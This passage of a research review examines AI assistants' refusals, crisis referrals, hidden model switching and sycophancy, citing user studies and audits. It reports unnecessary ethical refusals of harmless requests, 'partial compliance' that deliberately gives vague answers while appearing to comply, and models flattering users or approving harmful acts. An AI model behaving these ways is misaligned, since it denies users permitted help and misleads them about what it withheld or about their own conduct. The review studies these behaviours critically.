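| Attempted answer with an ethical disclaimer | 38% | 27% |
| Refusal on technical grounds | 16% | 13% |
| Refusal on ethical grounds | 8% | 4% |

Chatbot Arena makes refusals look especially bad because the user often sees a refusal beside an answer to the same request. Most people use one assistant at a time and don't know what another would have written. Its voters also chose to visit a site for comparing models, so they may not resemble ordinary users.

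Voters punished ethical refusals more than technical ones. If refusals mainly made people doubt the assistant's ability, the technical ones should have done worse. Pasch suggests that people take an ethical refusal as a judgement on them but accept a technical limit as a fact about the system. Another possibility is that the answers competing with the refusals differed in value. When one model declines to write a joke, the user can still get it from the other, but when one can't look up today's gold price, the price the other gives may be invented and worth little.

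Many ethical refusals also seem to have been unnecessary. OpenAI's moderation tool, which detects harmful content, did not flag 70% of the requests that models refused on ethical grounds, including some involving light-hearted jokes and cheating in video games. Users rarely preferred a refusal even when the tool had flagged the request. Refusals won 11% of their comparisons for flagged requests and 7% for unflagged ones.

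Increasing the length of an ethical refusal by one standard deviation raised its chance of winning by 9 percentage points. Pasch interprets this as voters rewarding effort and explanation. However, length raised the chance of winning by about 8 points across all types of reply, so voters may simply have favoured longer text. Refusals closer in meaning to the user's request gained a further 1.6 points, which is some evidence for mentioning the request instead of using a stock phrase.

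Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, tested whether refusals make users leave, which votes do not show. Language models' output is partly random, so the same model may refuse a request in one conversation and answer a nearly identical one in another. A difference in what the users do next therefore probably comes from the refusal. Kireyev used logs from 15 models to check whether users wrote again after the first reply. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and dataset that gave precise estimates, a refusal lowered the chance that the user would continue by about 3 to 17 percentage points. In the other six, it had no clear effect.

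Users who keep writing after a refusal are not necessarily content, because some are only retrying the refused request. The mixed result is still a useful check on the ratings. Zheng and colleagues' participants reported a large drop in willingness to return after a flat refusal, but nearly half of Kireyev's cases showed no detectable effect on behaviour. Here, as elsewhere, how much users trust an assistant can differ from how much they rely on it.

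### What a refusal implies about the user

The reason an assistant gives for declining a request also implies who is to blame. If it tells a woman who asks about fasting that it doesn't know enough about the subject, it takes the blame itself. Citing its guidelines puts the blame on the company, and calling fasting dangerous and irresponsible puts it on her for asking.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, used this idea to classify refusals. They sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models and used GPT-5.5 to label the replies, after checking its labels against human ones on 100 examples. The models declined 77% of the requests. Of these refusals, 70% gave ethical or legal reasons, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited the model's own rules and 1% claimed inability. The models therefore attributed refusals to a problem with the request far more often than to the system's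 rules or abilities, although Pasch's voters judged ethical refusals more harshly than technical ones.

Models also did little to soften the face threat. Nine in ten refusals were explicit, and none contained a hedge. OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of refusals, but by early 2026 the rate had fallen to between 0 and 4%. Instead, models offered other help in 55% of refusals and actually provided an alternative in 39%.

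A sympathetic refusal can also imply an accusation. When a user asked how to paralyse someone with a knife, Claude Sonnet 3.7 declined and urged anyone having thoughts of harming others to see a mental health professional. Li and colleagues argue that such concern treats the request as a sign of illness and can be as judgemental as open disapproval. A novelist researching a plot would find the refusal ordinary but the suggestion strange, because it replaces their reason for asking with the model's interpretation. About 40% of refusals of requests about suicide and self-harm described the request as wrong, even though clinical guidance calls for a non-judgemental attitude on these topics.

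Li and colleagues studied only the models' words and did not ask users how they felt. Every request in their study was harmful, so the models' disapproval was often accurate. The same words become a false accusation when the request is innocent, and Pasch's unflagged jokes suggest that models refuse many innocent requests. An assistant that can't tell whether a request is innocent can say what it won't do without commenting on the user. For example, it can say "I don't give doses for this drug" instead of "misusing drugs is dangerous and wrong", which implies that the user plans to misuse the drug.

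### Partial compliance and the honesty objection

Partial compliance avoids accusing the user, because the assistant never says it is declining anything. It also received the best ratings of any refusal, whichever motive the researchers had assigned. Zheng and colleagues recommend it particularly when the assistant can't tell what the user intends, and see it as a way to respect the user's autonomy while withholding dangerous detail.

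Their own definition makes the second claim hard to accept. They instructed GPT-4o to write partial replies that appear cooperative but are "deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete", with no statement that anything is missing. They call the result an "illusion of compliance". A user who doesn't know about a limit can't object to it or look elsewhere for the missing part. If the assistant is protecting him from himself, this is paternalism he doesn't notice, like the physician's lie to the widow in Dworkin's example.

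The ratings suggest that the concealment at least partly worked. Participants rated a flat refusal 4.18 points less compliant than a full answer, but partial compliance only 1.34 points less. They noticed they had received less, but many apparently did not see this as a refusal. They also rated partial compliance slightly more transparent than the explained refusal, in which the AI openly declined and said why. Researchers can't detect successful concealment by asking participants how transparent a reply seems.

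However, people may have liked these replies for their information rather than their concealment. Partial compliance gave more information about the subject than the other refusals did, and it also did not admit to declining. Participants might have been just as happy if the replies had included a sentence saying what was missing. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations, because no reply gave the same general information while openly stating its limits.

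Zheng and colleagues also did not measure what happens when people discover that an assistant held back information on purpose. Based on Mayer and colleagues' account of trust, the camper may at first think less of the assistant's ability because it seems to know little about making fire. Once he learns that it held back on purpose, he may doubt its integrity. He also has reason to doubt its earlier answers, since any of them might have been incomplete in the same way. A flat refusal would annoy him more at the time but would not give him this reason to doubt those answers.

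Users could plausibly discover that a vague answer left something out. The camper can ask which wood to use, or put the question to another assistant. Participants in an experiment with single replies could not do either. The omission can also do harm before the user discovers it. If a vague answer to the fasting woman leaves out precautions along with the menus, she may start her fast believing she has read everything she needs to know.

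Satisfaction alone is a poor argument for concealment. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer" (2026)*, people were more satisfied with hallucinations, meaning false answers presented as fact, than with refusals. A developer would not take that as a reason to have assistants give false answers.

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether existing models replied in the way their participants preferred. They gave nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 45 requests that looked harmless and 440 that looked harmful, each in versions with no stated motive, a benign one and a malicious one. The models adjusted their replies to the stated motive, and several tended to explain their refusals of malicious requests. They used partial compliance less often than the other kinds of refusal, and least often when the motive was malicious.

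One likely cause is that developers train assistants with reward models, which are programs that score possible replies. Zheng and colleagues had six reward models, including GPT-4o used as one, score all five kinds of reply. Partial compliance was often the lowest-scoring refusal, while several reward models gave flat refusal the top score when the motive was malicious. For the harmful-looking requests, two reward models ranked full compliance first whatever the motive, while others ranked it lower.

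Zheng and colleagues take the low scores as a sign that training undervalues what users prefer. But developers may also want the assistant not to mislead people, in which case a vague reply that hides what it leaves out deserves a low score. The researchers did not test whether the reward models scored these replies low because they were evasive.

Newer models may already be hiding their refusals more often. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes tests in which researchers asked models to repeat Wikipedia text on social issues. Newer models such as GPT-5 increasingly gave replies that implied some compliance but did not do what the user had asked. Li and colleagues, by contrast, recorded blunt refusals, probably because they tested harmful requests rather than encyclopedia text. If so, users are most likely to get hidden refusals to borderline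 requests, where they have the best claim to an answer.

### Saying what is left out

An assistant can give general information and say what it is withholding. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* presents a training method, introduced with GPT-5, that often produces such replies. Earlier models learned mainly to decide whether a request was acceptable, and then answered or refused. The new method trains the model based on whether its reply is safe, so it can answer the safe part of a request when the user's purpose is unclear.

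Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, the technical paper behind the method, give the rule for scoring replies during training:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. In an invented example, a full answer to a risky question scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a flat refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and a safe general answer scores 0.6 and 1. Multiplying the scores gives rewards of 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so the model learns to give the general answer. Adding them instead would reward the full answer almost as much as the flat refusal, 0.9 against 1.1.

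OpenAI illustrates the change with a question about the battery, wiring and current needed to set off a small firework charge from a distance. Its earlier model o3 fully answered one version of the question but flatly refused another that asked for the same information in more suspicious words. GPT-5 said it would not give detailed instructions and listed the figures it was leaving out. It then referred the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers or a circuit template without numbers.

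The user can see exactly where this help stops. Partial compliance, as Zheng and colleagues define it, would have hidden that limit. The reply is still restrictive. Although a licensed technician preparing a legal display knows that information is being withheld, he gets none of the figures that o3 had supplied.

The method also doesn't guarantee that the model will tell users when it has left something out. Yuan and colleagues teach the model to choose between a direct answer, a safe completion and a refusal with redirection. A refusal must include a brief reason, but a safe completion only has to give high-level guidance that stays within safety limits and omits operational detail. The helpfulness score rewards "transparent, well-reasoned refusals", but a model could also score well with a smooth general answer that never mentions the omission. That may be one reason why GPT-5 sometimes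 appears to comply when it has not.

Yuan and colleagues tested safe-completion training on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, using a model to grade helpfulness from 1 to 4. In a controlled comparison, the training raised the score for safe replies to malicious prompts by more than one point. Part of this gain comes from the grading scale, which by definition gives a hard refusal the lowest score. The scale also gives a 3 to a reply that partly addresses the request, whether or not the assistant says the answer is partial. The scale does not measure whether users trust the assistant more.

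Pasch's data are the best evidence that users will tolerate openness. Replies that raised an ethical concern but still attempted the task won 27% of their comparisons with ordinary answers, while ethical refusals won 4%. After controlling for model and reply length, Pasch found that a disclaimer lowered the chance of winning by about 7 percentage points and a refusal by about 37. But a reply with a disclaimer may withhold very little. In Pasch's example, a model says that it does not encourage gambling and then supplies the betting formulas the user wanted. The figures show that a stated reservation only slightly lowers a reply's chance of winning when help follows, but they are weaker evidence about replies that openly leave out part of what the user asked for.

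A direct test would give people the same partial answer to their own question, with or without a note on what is missing, and later tell everyone what the assistant had withheld. Until someone runs this test, openness looks like the safer choice for a designer. It will probably make users somewhat less satisfied at first, but concealment could make them doubt every earlier answer if they discover it.

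The statement of limits can be brief. GPT-5.2 Instant's archery answer also stated its limits, but at such length that OpenAI changed the model. For the fasting woman, one sentence would be enough: "I've described foods that are easy to digest, but left out exact portions because they depend on your health." She can then tell the assistant about her health or ask someone else.

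## Redirecting users to other help, topics or models

Besides referring the fasting woman to a dietitian, an assistant can steer her to a safer topic by offering recipes for light dinners. The company behind the assistant can also send her message to a model it considers more careful. She will notice the referral and may notice the change of topic, but she is unlikely to notice the change of model.

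Most of the research concerns people who talk to assistants about their mental health, where a mistake can be fatal. The findings may not apply to lower-stakes referrals, such as sending someone to an accountant.

### Sending people to human help

Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, asked both users and clinicians about such referrals. They surveyed 53 people in the United States, of whom 32 used language models for mental health support and 21 provided such support themselves, mostly as therapists, psychologists or psychiatrists. They then interviewed 6 of the users and 10 of the professionals. The sample was small, and only 13 of the surveyed users had ever met a refusal. Participants also volunteered, so people with strong feelings on the subject may be overrepresented. The study can therefore show how referrals go wrong, but it can't be used to estimate how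 often they do.

Tang and colleagues count redirections as refusals. They divide a user's experience of a refusal into five phases: what the user expected beforehand, what triggered the refusal, how the assistant worded it, where it sent the user, and what happened afterwards. Standard safety tests measure only whether the assistant declined the right requests, so they miss most of these phases.

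One man went through nearly all the phases. Newspaper articles and other people's accounts had led him to think of ChatGPT as a friend. When it would not discuss something with him, he was furious ("how dare you?") and felt he was losing a friend. Someone who thought of ChatGPT as a search engine would probably have minded less. Yet he later concluded that "ChatGPT did the right thing by telling me to seek assistance", and wished he had listened earlier. If he had rated the conversation straight afterwards, he would have called it a failure. He lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre, so he could act on the advice.

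Others could not, including a woman with a disability who found that suggestions to take a walk or enjoy nature ignored how she lived. She was also wary of the standard referral to 988, the American crisis line, because a call can bring the police to the door.

Another man remarked that a single drink now made him tired, although he could manage a couple when he was young. The assistant replied that it could not give medical advice and that he should speak to a doctor. It had mistaken a remark about ageing for a medical question, so this was an interpretive override as well as a referral. He felt "infantilized", and told the researchers that he had a telephone and knew he could see a doctor. The misreading made him doubt the assistant's ability, and because it no longer seemed to be on his side, he also began to wonder what would happen to the things he had told it.

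The professionals were more sympathetic to referrals. They reasoned that nobody can predict how a distressed person will react to a language model's reply, so referring the person to a human is the safest default. One conceded that a bare crisis number could feel as if the AI were "hanging up on them". She suggested asking the person which of two services they would be more likely to use, which leaves them a choice.

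The survey also asked both groups to rate real refusals that the researchers had collected from news reports and Reddit. On a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful, professionals gave an average of 4.07, close to the neutral midpoint of 4, and users gave 3.64. Tang and colleagues report these figures only descriptively, and the 0.43 gap could easily be due to chance because the groups were small and their answers varied widely. The groups also judged different cases, because users saw ones that matched their own use and professionals saw a random selection.

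Across both groups, people rated the long-term effects of a refusal (4.07) higher than its short-term effects (3.49). That fits the case of the man who changed his mind, but most of these ratings were guesses about how a refusal would affect a stranger.

California's Senate Bill 243, which the governor approved in October 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to make crisis referrals. According to the text in ETO AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)*, an operator must keep a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, including a notice that refers users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line. Operators must also publish details of the protocol, according to an analysis that the California Assembly prepared for another chatbot bill in 2026. Built In explains that the law applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social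 needs and exempts those for customer service or productivity. A general assistant that people use both for spreadsheets and for company does not clearly belong to either group. Tang and colleagues worry that such laws reward standard messages that are easy to defend in court, the kind their participants found dismissive.

### When the user declines the referral

The California rule applies when someone first mentions suicide. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, tested what happens next. In September 2026 they ran 2,550 scripted conversations, 150 with each of 17 chatbots from eight companies.

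Every conversation opened with one of 15 statements that clinicians had written at three levels of severity, from a passive wish to be dead to an intention to die that day. When the chatbot recommended outside help, the script replied, "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you." If the chatbot still recommended help, the script declined again, up to ten times. The script then changed the subject to medieval history for ten more messages. The researchers defined persistence as the number of refusals after which the chatbot was still recommending help, from 0 if it stopped after the first refusal to 10 if it never stopped.

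All 17 chatbots referred the user to help in every conversation, nearly always in the first reply and with a named service. They all did well by the standard of the California rule. After the first refusal they differed widely, with average persistence ranging from 0.01 for Claude Opus 5.5 to 9.94 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The table shows six of the chatbots in order of persistence.

| Chatbot | Still recommending help after ten refusals | Recommended help again after the change of subject | Replies to refusals that asked about the user's safety | Replies to refusals that asked what stood in the way of getting help |
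|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.3% | 99.3% | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.0% | 89.3% | 97.0% | 1.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 20.7% | 54.7% | 99.2% | 0.0% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.0% | 8.0% | 79.9% | 12.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.0% | 1.3% | 83.5% | 1.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0% | 76.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |

Persistence alone is a poor guide to how well a chatbot looked after the user. It was counted only up to the first reply without a referral, even if the chatbot made the referral again later. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always dropped the referral at the first refusal, but it returned to it in three-quarters of conversations. It also asked about the user's safety in every reply while the user was declining help. DeepSeek V4 Pro dropped the referral almost as fast and hardly ever returned to it. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept repeating the referral but seldom asked whether the user was safe.

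The chatbots rarely asked why the user didn't want help. Of the 8,818 replies that urged outside help, 173 (2.0%) asked what was stopping the user from getting it. The most persistent chatbots wrote a large share of those replies, so they weigh heavily in this average. But even GLM 5.3, which asked most often, did so in only about one reply in eight.

The danger a user described had surprisingly little effect on how persistently the chatbots made referrals. They continued through an average of 3.01 refusals from a user who passively wished to be dead and 4.27 from one who intended to die. But they returned to the referral later 68% of the time if the user had stated an intention to die, compared with 40% otherwise.

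Nepal and colleagues compared older and newer versions of five of the chatbots, and the newer version persisted less each time. Persistence fell by about half in the two OpenAI lines and only slightly in the Gemini line, which had started near the maximum. The two Claude lines had little room to fall because they started near zero. The data don't show why persistence fell. It could be a side effect of making models less tiresome in general, since a model that learns not to repeat unwanted advice about fasting may also learn not to repeat a crisis number. When OpenAI (2026) announced the retirement of several older models in January, it also promised to address "overly cautious or preachy responses".

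The audit tested chatbots with a script instead of human users, so it provides no evidence on whether persistence makes people trust an assistant less, leave or seek help. The script declined in the same words every time, whereas real people explain themselves and waver. The researchers also accessed the models directly, without the extra instructions and safety systems that companies may add to their apps.

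Even so, the results show a dilemma for designers, because repeating the referral may drive the person away. By the tenth refusal the user has said that no one will ever understand them, and giving the same number again is unlikely to change their mind. A therapist in Tang and colleagues' study said that when she has to call for emergency help against clients' wishes, they say they will tell her nothing from then on. She can try to repair the relationship over the following weeks, which a chatbot is much less able to do.

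Dropping the referral may leave someone in danger with no route to help except the one they have just turned down. It may also make them more dependent on the chatbot. Chatbots that stopped recommending help sooner were much more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support (a rank correlation of −0.80, where −1 is a perfect inverse match). In one exchange, Claude Opus 5 gave crisis numbers for two countries. When the user declined them, it answered, "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere," and asked about safety in the same reply. A lonely person may find that answer much kinder than another phone number and then have even less reason to call anyone.

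Refusing a referral is also the usual response. Nepal and colleagues cite research in which only a minority of people who saw crisis line details while searching online about suicide went on to call. An assistant therefore needs a plan for the person who says no. They suggest borrowing from courses that train laypeople to help someone in a suicidal crisis by asking what makes getting help difficult and working on that problem, instead of either repeating the advice or abandoning it. The woman who feared a visit from the police would have had a clear answer to that question, and an assistant that knew it could have discussed whom else she might tell. Nobody has yet tested whether this approach works when a chatbot uses it.

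Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, coined the term "abrupt refusal secondary harm" for the psychological harm a chatbot causes when it suddenly breaks off an emotional conversation for safety reasons. They compare this to a therapist dropping a patient without warning, which professional ethics forbids because it can cause distress and mistrust. Someone who turned to a chatbot because they had nobody else may take the refusal as another rejection and become less willing to look for help anywhere.

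They propose a staged alternative called the Compassionate Completion Standard. Under it, the assistant explains its limits before any crisis. In a crisis, it acknowledges the user's feelings, says that a safety rule applies and offers at least two options, such as a calming exercise or drafting a message to a friend. It then helps the user plan the next step, asks whether the plan suits them and invites them to come back. One sample question is about what might make reaching out easier, which is close to what Nepal and colleagues found missing.

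The paper presents no new data and bases its hypothesis on theories of human attachment and reports from individual users, including one anonymous social media post. Its proposed wording could also irritate users who are calm. At the first sign of danger, Ni and Yang's assistant says, "Let's slow down for a moment." ChatGPT users had earlier resented very similar phrases from GPT-5.2 Instant because they were not upset. A person in real distress may welcome the stages, but a false alarm would put a calm user through all of them.

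The audit gives some idea of how common abrupt endings are now. In its tests, the three chatbots that pressed hardest for outside help were far less likely than the others to offer to continue the conversation when replying to refusals. Gemini 3.7 Flash, one of the three, made that offer in 0.7% of its replies, while each of the other chatbots made it in at least 82.5%.

### Steering the conversation to a safer topic

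An assistant can also redirect a user within the conversation, by answering a different question or suggesting another subject. Tang and colleagues interviewed a user who relied on ChatGPT for support and spiritual guidance. When she was thinking about ways to use a prayer in a ritual, it told her, "I can't break curses for you," though she had not asked it to. At other times it offered to talk about fiction instead. She found this insulting and blamed a Western idea of what counts as normal. The offer of fiction implied that her religious practice was made up.

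The woman with a disability objected instead that redirections of this kind, which she called "soft" refusals, were "camouflaged" for regular users. The stock phrases appeared inside paragraphs that seemed to continue the conversation, so she had trouble telling what was happening. She said this polluted the voice of the thing that was supposed to support her. The first flat refusals she received had made her feel ashamed, but she still preferred them because they at least let her know that something she had said had triggered the system.

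This is one person's view, and it conflicts with the ratings of partial compliance, where people preferred replies that did not admit to declining. Both may be right, because the raters saw each chatbot only briefly, whereas she had used hers long enough to recognise its stock phrases. She thought that soft refusals might feel gentler to newcomers. If she is typical, a developer who tests replies on first-time users will choose a style that its most regular users come to distrust.

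A model may also change the topic because of something the user said in an earlier conversation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that a model writes when a conversation contains signs of serious danger. ChatGPT can consult these notes in later conversations and then calm the user down, withhold details or redirect to something safer. The notes last for a limited time and cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others. Using earlier context makes sense, because a question about medicines means something different when the person asking it talked about suicide the day before. In OpenAI's own tests on difficult cases, the notes improved safe responses by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

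OpenAI also checked whether the notes worsened ordinary chats and found that users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without them. That is reassuring for most people, whose conversations should rarely produce a relevant note, but less so for someone the system has misjudged. If the fasting woman had once discussed a suicidal character in her novel, a mistaken note could make ChatGPT steer her away from the menus, and nothing in her current message would explain why.

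### Switching to another model

In September 2025, OpenAI began answering some users' messages with a different model from the one they had chosen. Subscribers could choose a model, and some chose GPT-4o, an older one known for its warmth. On 2 September, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers. This would happen "regardless of which model a person first selected". OpenAI's tests had shown that reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently.

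Many users learned of the change only when GPT-4o's replies began to sound different. At the end of the month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained the system in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. When a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", ChatGPT might switch to a reasoning model or to GPT-5. The switch was temporary and made separately for each message. ChatGPT would name the active model if asked, so users had to suspect a switch before they could find out about it. The description had also widened from acute distress to emotional topics in general, which covers much of what people discussed with GPT-4o when they used it as a companion.

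Nield reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that users could not turn off the model switching. One user complained of "silent overrides" and said the model menu was now just for show. By offering the menu, the company had appeared to promise that it would respect the user's choice, so switching models secretly gave people a reason to doubt its integrity, however good the replies were.

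OpenAI had evidence that the switch made conversations safer. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), clinicians who compared answers to difficult messages about psychosis, suicide and emotional dependence on AI found 39 to 52% fewer undesirable answers from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. OpenAI ran the comparison and set the goals, with advice from clinicians, and pairs of experts agreed on whether an answer was desirable only 71 to 77% of the time. Despite these limits, a reduction of that size is hard to dismiss when conversations involve suicide.

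In the same document, OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false alarms. It estimates that 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If the router reacts to emotional topics in general, it will switch many people who are in no danger. Switching them comes close to meeting all of Dworkin's conditions for paternalism.

#### The #keep4o protests

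Users who wanted OpenAI to leave GPT-4o alone protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o. The protest began before the routing did, in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for subscribers within days and retired it on 13 February 2026.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts from 381 accounts, written from 6 to 14 August 2025. The posts concern the first removal of GPT-4o, so they aren't evidence about routing, but they show how people reacted when OpenAI chose a model for them. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o and 13% described dependence on it for work. One user compared OpenAI to "a tyrant parent yanking the plate away" and claiming to know what the child wanted.

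Lai then tested whether people who felt deprived of a choice framed their complaint as a matter of rights. She searched the posts for phrases about lost choice, graded by strength, and for phrases about rights, consent and having a say. Rights language appeared in about 15% of posts that mentioned lost choice weakly, plainly or not at all, but in 52% of posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed". Expressions of grief did not jump in the same way. This looks like reactance, but the 52% comes from only 31 posts, and people who write "forced" may also be more inclined to write about rights anyway.

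Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, covers the routing as well. Wu collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026, and had GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model in dispute, sort the 57,419 that were clear enough to classify. The results bear on trust and steering in several places:

- 5,746 posts demanded an end to changes in the model's behaviour, a category that includes routing, safety mechanisms and other restrictions.
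- 8,787 posts were mainly about how OpenAI had handled the dispute and whether users could trust it.
- 8,403 posts gave trust, emotional support or the continuity of a relationship as a reason to keep GPT-4o.

People could therefore trust the model and distrust the company that ran it, a distinction that Manzini and colleagues propose in theory. But Wu's category for trust in the model is broad and includes both users who found GPT-4o comforting and users who found it dependable.

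Wu also found that among posts opposing changes in the model's behaviour, 39% said the alternatives were not as good, 30% praised GPT-4o's style or the quality of its answers, and only 15% appealed to users' rights. Half of the posts demanding more control over the choice of model appealed to users' rights. This suggests that people who objected to routing and restrictions were more often unhappy with the replies they received than opposed on principle.

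That conclusion is tentative. Wu's category combines routing with other changes, and the coding checks so far cover only the reasons, on a sample of 200 posts. The protesters were also unusual. They averaged about ten posts per account, and OpenAI reported in January 2026 that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, though that is still a lot of people in a service with hundreds of millions of users.

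#### Whether the newer models were colder

Many protesters said that GPT-4o's successors lacked empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested this by running 14 scripted emotional conversations five times each with three OpenAI models. Each conversation had ten turns, which gave 2,100 replies in total. The scripts included a suicidal user, a lonely pensioner and a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm. A language model then scored each reply out of 10 against criteria that a clinical psychologist had written.

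| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were small enough to be chance, but the other two were not. GPT-5-mini recognised danger better than GPT-4o but was also more likely to give advice that the criteria counted as unsafe. At some moments, scores were much worse than the averages. As the 17-year-old began to disclose self-harm, GPT-4o's score for recognising the crisis fell to 3.6, while GPT-5-mini's never went below 7.8. Some of the people who most wanted GPT-4o back may have been talking to a model that would miss the signs if they were in danger.

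Keeman and Keeman conclude that users noticed a real change but misdiagnosed it. Their explanation is that GPT-4o was less predictable, and that people remember its best moments and overlook its failures. But o4-mini's empathy scores varied even more, and nobody campaigned to keep it for its warmth. They reply that few ordinary users talked to o4-mini, which may be true but leaves their explanation untested.

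The evidence that empathy stayed the same is weak in other ways. All three models were instructed to be warm, which may have hidden differences that ChatGPT users would notice. Average scores were close to 9 out of 10, which left little room for one model to stand out. The first author's company makes the scoring software, and no human rated the replies for comparison. The test also did not include the full-sized GPT-5 that ChatGPT switched people to. A user who called the new model cold may have meant its rhythm, humour or memory of how they usually talked, which the empathy score was not designed to measure.

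A designer who still wants to switch models could tell the user when it happens. A notice such as "A different model is answering this message because it concerns self-harm" would address the complaint about secrecy, though users whom the system had misread would see the misreading in writing. A button to switch back would restore the user's choice, but it would also let a person in crisis return to the model more likely to miss the danger. A company might reasonably offer the button for emotional topics in general and withhold it where there are signs of suicide. Neither measure would satisfy people who find the other model worse to talk to, which was the more common complaint in Wu's data.

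## Telling users they are wrong

Many of the #keep4o protesters missed GPT-4o's warmth, but the model was also prone to flattery. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that was "overly flattering or agreeable", as Sun and Wang (2026) recount in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model agrees with or flatters the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

Sycophancy and paternalism are opposite failures. A paternalistic assistant puts its own judgement in place of the user's, while a sycophantic one withholds a judgement the user could have used. Suppose the fasting woman says she told her worried sister to mind her own business. It would be overbearing for an assistant to lecture her about family, but congratulating her on setting a boundary would be no more helpful, although she would probably like it better. A developer who trains a model to stop lecturing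 can easily make it sycophantic, because users tend to welcome both less lecturing and more flattery.

### The cost of an unwelcome verdict

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 models side with the user. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong, and included only posts where the forum had blamed the poster. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. In one example, which The Decoder reports, someone had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top human answer said that visitors to such a park are supposed to take their rubbish home, but GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

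The researchers also tested the models on 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as lying about having sent documents. A typical model clearly approved or disapproved in about 1,430 of its replies. The models approved in 47% of such replies, so a typical model openly approved of roughly one statement in ten. It may have condoned others by simply helping.

Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States then tested how such agreement affects users. In two of them, participants imagined they had written one of the Reddit posts and read a reply that either defended or criticised the behaviour it described. One of these also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the other varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it. In the last experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own, for example over excluding someone, and discussed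 it for eight turns with a version of GPT-4o that either took their side or condemned them.

Afterwards, participants rated their own conduct and the AI. The questionnaire separated performance trust (whether the AI seemed dependable, capable, consistent and meticulous) from moral trust (whether it seemed, for instance, truthful, considerate and genuine). Performance trust roughly matches ability in Mayer and colleagues' account, and moral trust combines benevolence and integrity. The table shows how many points the ratings rose or fell when the reply took the user's side instead of criticising them. Participants rated trust from 0 to 7 and everything else from 1 to 7.

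| Rating | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, supposed author varied | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Performance trust | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Moral trust | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Intention to return for similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

When people discussed their own conflicts, disagreement lowered each kind of trust in the AI by a little under half a point. Participants thought the AI less capable as well as less kind, by almost the same amount. People apparently judge an adviser's competence partly by whether it agrees with them, so a low ability score after a disagreement is weak evidence that the AI gave a poor answer.

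But the criticism also made people less sure of themselves and more willing to make amends. When participants in the imagined conflicts wrote a message to the other person, 75% of those the reply had criticised apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those it had defended. This may be because the defending replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

The comparison was extreme. According to the preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the instructions for the live chats told the critical AI to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Few assistants talk to users like that, and a milder correction would probably reduce trust less. The experiments also had no neutral group, so they can't show whether disagreeing lowered trust or agreeing raised it. Cheng and colleagues had found that people often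 took neutral replies as approval, so an assistant that stays neutral to avoid giving offence may leave the user believing that it agrees.

### Why a balanced chatbot earned the most trust

In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 83 students discuss with a chatbot whether economic growth helps to protect the environment. The chatbot agreed with everything some students argued, always disagreed with others, and gave the rest one argument on each side. On a seven-point scale, trust averaged 5.49 for the balanced chatbot, 5.17 for the agreeing one and 4.56 for the opposing one. The opposing chatbot scored reliably lower than both of the others, but the difference between the balanced and agreeing chatbots could be due to chance.

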